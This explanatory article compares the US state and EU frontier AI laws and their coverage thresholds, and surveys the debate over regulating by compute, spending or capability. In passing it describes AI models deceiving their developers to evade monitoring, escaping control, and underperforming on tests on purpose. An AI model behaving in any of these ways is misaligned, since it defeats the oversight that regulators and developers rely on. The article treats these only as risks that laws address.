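# Which developers frontier AI laws leave out, and which ones critics still have to watch

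## What the frontier AI laws require and of whom

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union passed the first in 2024, as a chapter of its AI Act, a much broader law that also regulates things like hiring software. Three US states followed: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The state laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. All four laws mostly require companies to write down how they handle the risks of their models, publish part of what they write, and report when something goes badly wrong. None requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

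Supporters argue that frontier AI laws are fairer than public pressure alone. Without a law, a critic who wants better safety practices has to press companies one at a time, and the company under pressure can complain that its rivals face none. If a law binds every developer, the critic no longer has to pick a target, because all developers have the same duties and a regulator checks compliance. This argument holds only if the law does bind every developer, which depends on its definitions. Most of these definitions are based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

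### Training compute and open weights

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts little by little while the model processes text, images or other data. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this training takes is called training compute. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, the result is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) at which the three state laws begin to apply. A chip doing a million billion operations a second would take more than three thousand years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take nearly four months.

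Legislators favor compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance and know roughly whether it will cross the threshold. The finished model's capabilities are much harder to predict, so compute serves as a proxy for them.

A trained model consists of its weights. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or post them for anyone to download, run and modify. A model whose weights are posted this way is called open-weight. Its developer cannot recall it and has little means of seeing who uses it or for what.

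### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the oldest of the state laws, and the other two copy most of its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for most of the act's provisions.

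The act sorts developers using three definitions, each built on the one before. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, gives the full wording. A frontier model is a model that was trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to, so some duties can apply before the model is released. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls,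 or that share a controlling owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large.

Revenue determines a company's tier only once the company has crossed the compute threshold. A hypothetical start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. If its revenue reached $600 million the next year, it would become a large frontier developer the following January. A software company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue whose biggest model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP would not be a frontier developer and would have no obligations under the act, however good the model was.

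Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic version of the report contains mostly ordinary product information and nothing about danger: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

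The act requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights or tampering with them counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A model's deception of its own developer to get round monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. "Catastrophic" here means that a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than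 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so through one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers therefore have no duty to report many lesser failures, including many that would make the news.

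The act also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They may not punish or gag "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

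The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company judges a capability dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its own models internally. The act sets no limit on risk. The company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and it breaks the law if it then departs from them. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

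A large developer's transparency reports must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also have an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously, and it must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers.

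The frameworks and transparency reports are public, but developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly report on incidents containing only anonymised and aggregated information. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

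The California Legislature did not intend the act to bind every developer. Its findings at the head of the act include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Legislature also acknowledged there that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes. In its review, it must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training if the act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

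California's 2026 session seems not to have changed which developers SB 53 covers. Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. It adds a separate chapter to the Government Code without changing SB 53's definitions, and it expressly does not require developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the scheme voluntary. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) cites SB 53 as existing law and mentions no change to it. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative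 Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes no bill as amending SB 53. Two bills on its list, SB 1000 and AB 2713, amend the California AI Transparency Act, a different law with a similar name that covers matters such as provenance data on online content. Wiley's list is selective and dates from 4 September, so a minor amendment in another bill remains possible.

### New York and Illinois

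New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, then negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The codified article, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

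New York's law is mostly stricter than California's where the two differ. It gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying the conclusion. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use on a schedule other than every three months. The regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, may write rules and consider further reporting requirements. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only about equivalent federal reporting rules.

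New York's registration requirement may prove to be its most useful addition for outsiders. From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part. The statement names the company, its offices and its contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, pays a share of the office's costs, and faces a fine of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The office must publish the list of companies that have filed. California's SB 53 provides for no such list, so outsiders currently have to work out which companies it covers from published frameworks and estimates of training compute.

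New York's law is narrower on some points. It has no whistleblower section, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, a territorial limit that SB 53 lacks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

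Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally SB 315, combines the two laws. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, takes its 72-hour deadline, registration scheme and penalties from New York, and has whistleblower protections like California's. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and developers renew their registration every year. As in New York's law, the definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so the act doesn't apply to a model that a government agency trains for itself.

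The Illinois act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles these out as the requirement that neither California nor New York has. A large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor receives the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This would give critics an outsider's account of whether a company did what it had promised, which no other state law provides. But because the audit would measure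 the company against its own promises, a company that fully followed a weak framework could still pass.

These duties take effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the registration and whistleblower duties and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties. The sections on basic transparency reports and incident reports set no later date, so going by the text, they take effect with the act in 2027. As of October 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws with duties in effect.

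Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three statutes together create a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. That is a fair description for companies that meet the statutes' definitions. But the states have aligned their exclusions as well as their duties. A developer that stays below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California is also below it in New York and Illinois, and a fourth state that copied the same text would not cover any more companies.

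### The European Union's AI Act

The EU sets a much lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Because that definition is open to interpretation, the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American figure, for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Models below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose, and models above it can fail to, such as one that only transcribes speech.

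The requirements for providers at this level are mainly paperwork. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative within it.

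The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users. No state law has an equivalent power. A model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP is already in the Act's systemic-risk class, but SB 53 doesn't cover it, however capable it is, until the Legislature changes the threshold.

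Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Because the Act itself requires mitigation, the Commission can dispute whether a company has done enough as well as whether it has kept its own commitments. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that makes these duties concrete, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers can show compliance either by following the Code or by other means.

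These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single penalty in any of the state laws.

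Providers of similar models can face different compliance deadlines. Those that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, while a model released there a month later had to comply from its first day. For ten more months, two companies can sell comparable models in Europe while the Commission can enforce these duties against only one of them.

### The four laws side by side

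| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue line | Territorial hook | Open weights | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the text | No exemption | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 (most provisions) |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No exemption | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
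| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | No general clause; registration for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois | No exemption | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative); above 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Model placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based | Partial exemption, lost if the model has systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025, 2 August 2027 |

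## The main views on who should be covered

People who agree that frontier models need rules can still have different models in mind. In 2023 two policy researchers, Toner and Fist, ran workshops on how a regulator should define frontier AI, and they distinguished two meanings of the term. The first covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the group changes as the field advances. The second covers all models above some level of risk, so the group keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning was more workable because the newest models' abilities are the most uncertain. But they granted that the second reflects the reason for regulating at all, which is the worry that some models could do severe harm.

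A fixed compute threshold doesn't match either meaning for long. When a legislature first sets it, it covers only the few newest models. As chips get cheaper, it covers more and more ordinary models, and as training methods improve, it misses capable models trained with less compute. Few people in this debate dispute this. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to burden a harmless developer or to miss a dangerous one, and over what a legislature could measure instead of compute.

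### Cover only the largest developers

One argument for a narrow law is that dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the most expensive models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. This is because, for a given type of model, more training compute generally brings more capability. Toner and Fist noted that the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023, so a high threshold exempts small developers without a separate exemption. Large companies can also meet the duties more easily. A firm with thousands of employees can assign a team to write a safety framework and answer an auditor's questions, whereas a start-up of twenty would have to take engineers off its product.

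The same reasoning lies behind SB 53's stated aim of sparing smaller companies (finding (k) in AGORA's copy of the statute). In finding (l) the Legislature observed that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. For those companies the act largely turned an existing practice into a duty, which is a reason to expect a modest cost. In finding (n) the Legislature conceded that smaller developers may need a law in the future. It postponed the question of regulating them and did not claim that they are safe.

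The act's yearly review of definitions follows the same policy. The Department of Technology must recommend changes that keep "frontier developer" limited to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" limited to well-resourced ones. If a company uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model in 2029, the Legislature intends the threshold to be above that model's compute by then, but future legislators would have to raise it.

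The libertarian Reason Foundation defends the act on similar grounds. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act for requiring disclosure and incident reports without imposing technical mandates or requiring approval before release. Nobody yet agrees on which model behaviours are dangerous or how to test for them, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules now would be guessing. A narrow disclosure law lets companies experiment and gives the state information for better rules later. But Reason Foundation also worries that the threshold will become outdated. It cites a pattern of training efficiency doubling every 16 months. If that continued, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model four years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The law would then miss the new model but still cover older, less efficient ones. So even in this favourable account,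 the act's value depends on California updating its definition.

Another problem with a narrow law is that it collects little of the evidence that would show when to widen it. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it, and it places no requirements on companies that have never trained a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a clause from an earlier draft that would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature, with a proposal, on finding that less well-resourced developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The Legislature would still have had to pass a law before the act could cover those developers. The final act omits the clause,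 so no official has the specific job of saying when the "future" in finding (n) has arrived.

### Cover companies instead of models

A legislature that wants to regulate only the biggest developers could also identify them by what they spend on AI research and development, and then regulate each company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They wrote before SB 53 passed and used the vetoed SB 1047 as their main example, but both bills start from the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

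Critics of training-compute thresholds argue that compute is becoming a bad proxy, though they accept that the law often has to use proxies. Training compute made sense as a measure when a model's abilities came mostly from the size of its training run. In 2024, OpenAI released its o1 models, which learn to reason at length before answering and do better when they get more computing time per question. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

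Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Developers now use models to generate training data for other models, and a statute would have to specify whether the computing used to produce that data counts. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, someone has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. It is harder to decide what to count when a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but they expect states to choose different ones, even under similar wording, and companies to favour whichever count keeps them outside the law. Toner and Fist earlier expected the same behaviour from companies, comparing it to bank customers splitting up large transactions because banks must report any above $10,000.

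Other dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a hostile government build powerful models. It might combine hundreds of small models, each under the threshold, into one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but under a law that covers only the agent, regulators could overlook what the two can do together.

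American regulators approve drugs one by one, since a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Many rules for banks and insurers already depend on the firm's size and other characteristics instead, because these firms' products change quickly and a failure in their internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and a legislator without technical training can follow it.

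Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and say a legislature could count only spending on compute or combine several tests. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

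This trigger would cover some companies that the state laws miss. The software company in the earlier example, which has tens of billions in revenue and whose best model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be covered if it spent enough. A laboratory that had not yet trained or sold anything would also be covered if it planned to spend enough. Cheaper computing would not by itself bring more ordinary developers under the law. Regulators would also no longer have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because they could require the company to report on all its models at regular intervals.

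The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one, for instance in banking and labour law. They add that such a split would be easy to notice among so few firms.

They are more worried about developers who spend little. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a spending test would miss most of the developers who built them. They say they have no very good answer to this. A second set of company rules might work if there were only a few dangerous developers, but they doubt the number would stay small. Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail anyway without close international coordination. They most confidently support strengthening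 critical infrastructure against attack. They would still want company-based rules, because the most advanced laboratories would continue to create risks that nobody else does.

The proposal is persuasive about the leading laboratories, but it mostly replaces one measurement problem with an accounting problem. Someone has to decide how much of a data centre, or of an engineer's salary, counts as spending on advanced general-purpose AI. Outsiders would also find it hard to check a private company's research budget, which would make it harder for critics to tell which companies the law covers.

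### Cover models by what they can do

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado argues that laws concerned with capability should regulate it directly. She says the 10^26 FLOP threshold never had a strong technical basis. The Biden administration introduced it in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had crossed it, and the states then copied it. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2030.

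Maldonado also points out that a developer can start from a model that is already capable. In distillation, for example, the developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Two models with identical abilities can then fall under different rules. Harmless developers pay what she calls a compliance tax, regulators spread their attention over too many companies, and the rules may still not cover a dangerous model.

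She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on the capabilities that make catastrophes possible. The center would consult industry and revise the definition regularly. She sees a partial precedent in the EU's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

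Maldonado wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and also to keep the regulated group small. It can do both only while few models are dangerous. Suppose that in 2027 three models can give expert help with a biological weapon, and by 2030 three hundred can. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would have to cover all three hundred, while one based on the frontier would cover the newest few and exempt the rest, though none of them had become any safer. Toner and Fist described this ambiguity, and asking experts to update the definition doesn't resolve it, because Congress would have to tell them which aim comes first.

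The usual objection to capability-based definitions is that a developer needs to know before training whether the law will apply. California's yearly review must also weigh this point. A model's abilities become clear only after training and testing, and by then it may be too late for some safeguards to matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. At present the public depends largely on developers to look for these abilities.

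These objections are strong when capability is the only test, but weaker when it is used alongside compute. The EU already combines the two. Its compute threshold gives developers early notice, and the Commission can then exempt a weaker model or add a capable one. In 2023, Toner and Fist discussed two such designs: a regulator could start with a narrow definition and add models to it, or start with a broad one and let companies earn an exemption. The broad version reverses the incentive problem, because a company must run the tests and show the results to get an exemption. But it also imposes at least some paperwork on every company it covers.

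How much advance notice a company needs depends on the duty. Rules on securing a model's weights or supervising its training have to apply from the beginning. A duty to report at release can apply later, because a developer that discovers an unexpected ability in testing can still describe it in the report. A law could therefore use compute to decide who has the early duties and capability to decide who has the later ones.

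### Cover every capable developer, or accept a handicap

Other critics think narrow laws are both unsafe and unfair. If a small company, a Chinese laboratory or the publisher of an open-weight model can build something as dangerous as the leading products, exempting that developer leaves the danger in place. Companies the law covers pay for audits, disclose their incidents and perhaps delay releases, while their exempt rivals do none of this. Customers may then move to those rivals, which would shift business towards the developers with the fewest safeguards.

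Governor Newsom made the safety half of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

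The Chinese company DeepSeek became a concrete example in this argument in January 2025, when it released its R1 model, which reportedly cost about $6 million. CSIS says computing for the whole project seems to have cost much more. It thinks concern about DeepSeek probably explains why an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators later removed that clause, and CSIS suggests they did so because a law that names one technique misses small, powerful models made with another.

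According to Reason Foundation, Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. The bill also doesn't name techniques. Its test is company-based, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but its $100 million threshold is a tenth of theirs, which shows that a spending test can be broad as well as narrow.

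Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory review of AI models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the results and submit to independent evaluation, and would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

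The venture capitalist David Sacks responded that the draft bill reaches too far. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his post of 17 October, in which he objects to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure. He writes that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. The EU already uses 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for systemic risk, so the dispute is partly over whether American law should adopt the EU's threshold.

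Those who defend exemptions are concerned about more than start-ups' costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a low threshold pushes a market towards concentration, because large companies absorb compliance costs more easily. An incumbent can gain from a rule even if it has to follow it too, and Toner and Fist listed capture by powerful incumbents among the risks of regulating this field. Researchers who publish open models worry that a duty to monitor a model's use may in practice prevent them from publishing it. A wider law also might not reach foreign rivals, which may have no local office or assets for a regulator to act against.

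The size of the handicap depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53 it is probably small for companies that already published frameworks and model reports. It would be much larger under a law that let an official take a company's best model off the market while an exempt rival kept selling a similar one. Who is covered therefore matters more as the duties get heavier, and the proposals now in Congress would impose heavier duties than any law the states have passed.

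### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the main federal effort. On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft placed its main safety duties on developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California does. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

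The lawmakers behind the draft then split it into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with four other members from both parties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin of Florida defends the bill with the argument for narrow scope: "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops California's revenue test. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two higher tiers that depend on both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The duties below come from Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers beneath it.

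| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; public registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation |

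This comes close to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, a law covering companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and also spend at least a certain amount. The FRONTIER Act would classify some companies differently than California's SB 53 does. The start-up in the earlier example, with $80 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and hire an auditor if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would be in California's upper tier but the bottom federal tier.

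The hybrid still leaves gaps. A company must meet both financial tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money but sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier. The software company with a 6 × 10^25 FLOP model would not be covered at all, however much it spent. Such a test also needs a detailed definition of spending. The hybrid's definition includes money "paid or incurred" on development, training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it for reporting or tax purposes.

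The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to aim for a level that covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account that algorithms and hardware become more efficient. Greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce the same model. The Under Secretary could exempt companies that were no longer at the frontier, but could not add a dangerous one below 10^26. The bill's coverage tests depend only on compute and money, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do.

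Capability does matter to one of its powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from a frontier developer in any tier on a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. A federal exclusion would therefore matter more than a state one. If smaller developers became dangerous, as the California Legislature thought they might, the bill could bar the state from passing the further law it had considered.

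By the start of December 2026 the bill had not become law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, as Saxena reports, and for a floor vote in December on a package that could include the bill. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported changes don't include new compute, revenue or spending thresholds.

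Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to chair the committee that handles the bill. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters would have to introduce it again. Their bill will compete with Anthropic's draft and, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a bill on catastrophic risk that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted.

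### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk justifies burdening a company that has done nothing wrong, but much of it depends on facts that can be established. The most important is how long a dangerous ability stays confined to the companies that first develop it. If developers with smaller budgets need many years to catch up, legislators lose little by keeping a law narrow while they wait for evidence. If those developers need only a few months, the condition in California's finding (n) may be met before the Legislature next amends its definitions, and a spending test would fail as well as a revenue test.

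The choice between compute, spending and capability depends on how well and how early each predicts what a model can do. Maldonado's capability-based proposal works only if different evaluators can repeat the tests with similar results and a developer can't pass them by making its model underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending-based proposal works only if the dangerous work remains expensive. A compute threshold works only if training runs remain the main source of new abilities, or at least if developers who find other sources also keep making large training runs.

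Whether regulation puts developers at a competitive disadvantage depends on how much a framework and a yearly audit cost a company of fifty people, and whether buyers actually leave regulated developers for exempt ones. The effect of the exemptions also depends on what exempt developers do voluntarily. If most of them test their models and publish the results, the exemptions do the public little harm. Otherwise, outsiders have to find out for themselves what those models can do.

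## Whether compute thresholds catch the capable models

A compute threshold works well if the models above it are the ones that could do serious harm. Nobody can test that directly, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. But researchers have estimated the training compute of dozens of models and scored many of them on what they can do. Comparing compute with scores gives a fair idea of how often a threshold picks out the right ones.

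### Why lawmakers chose compute

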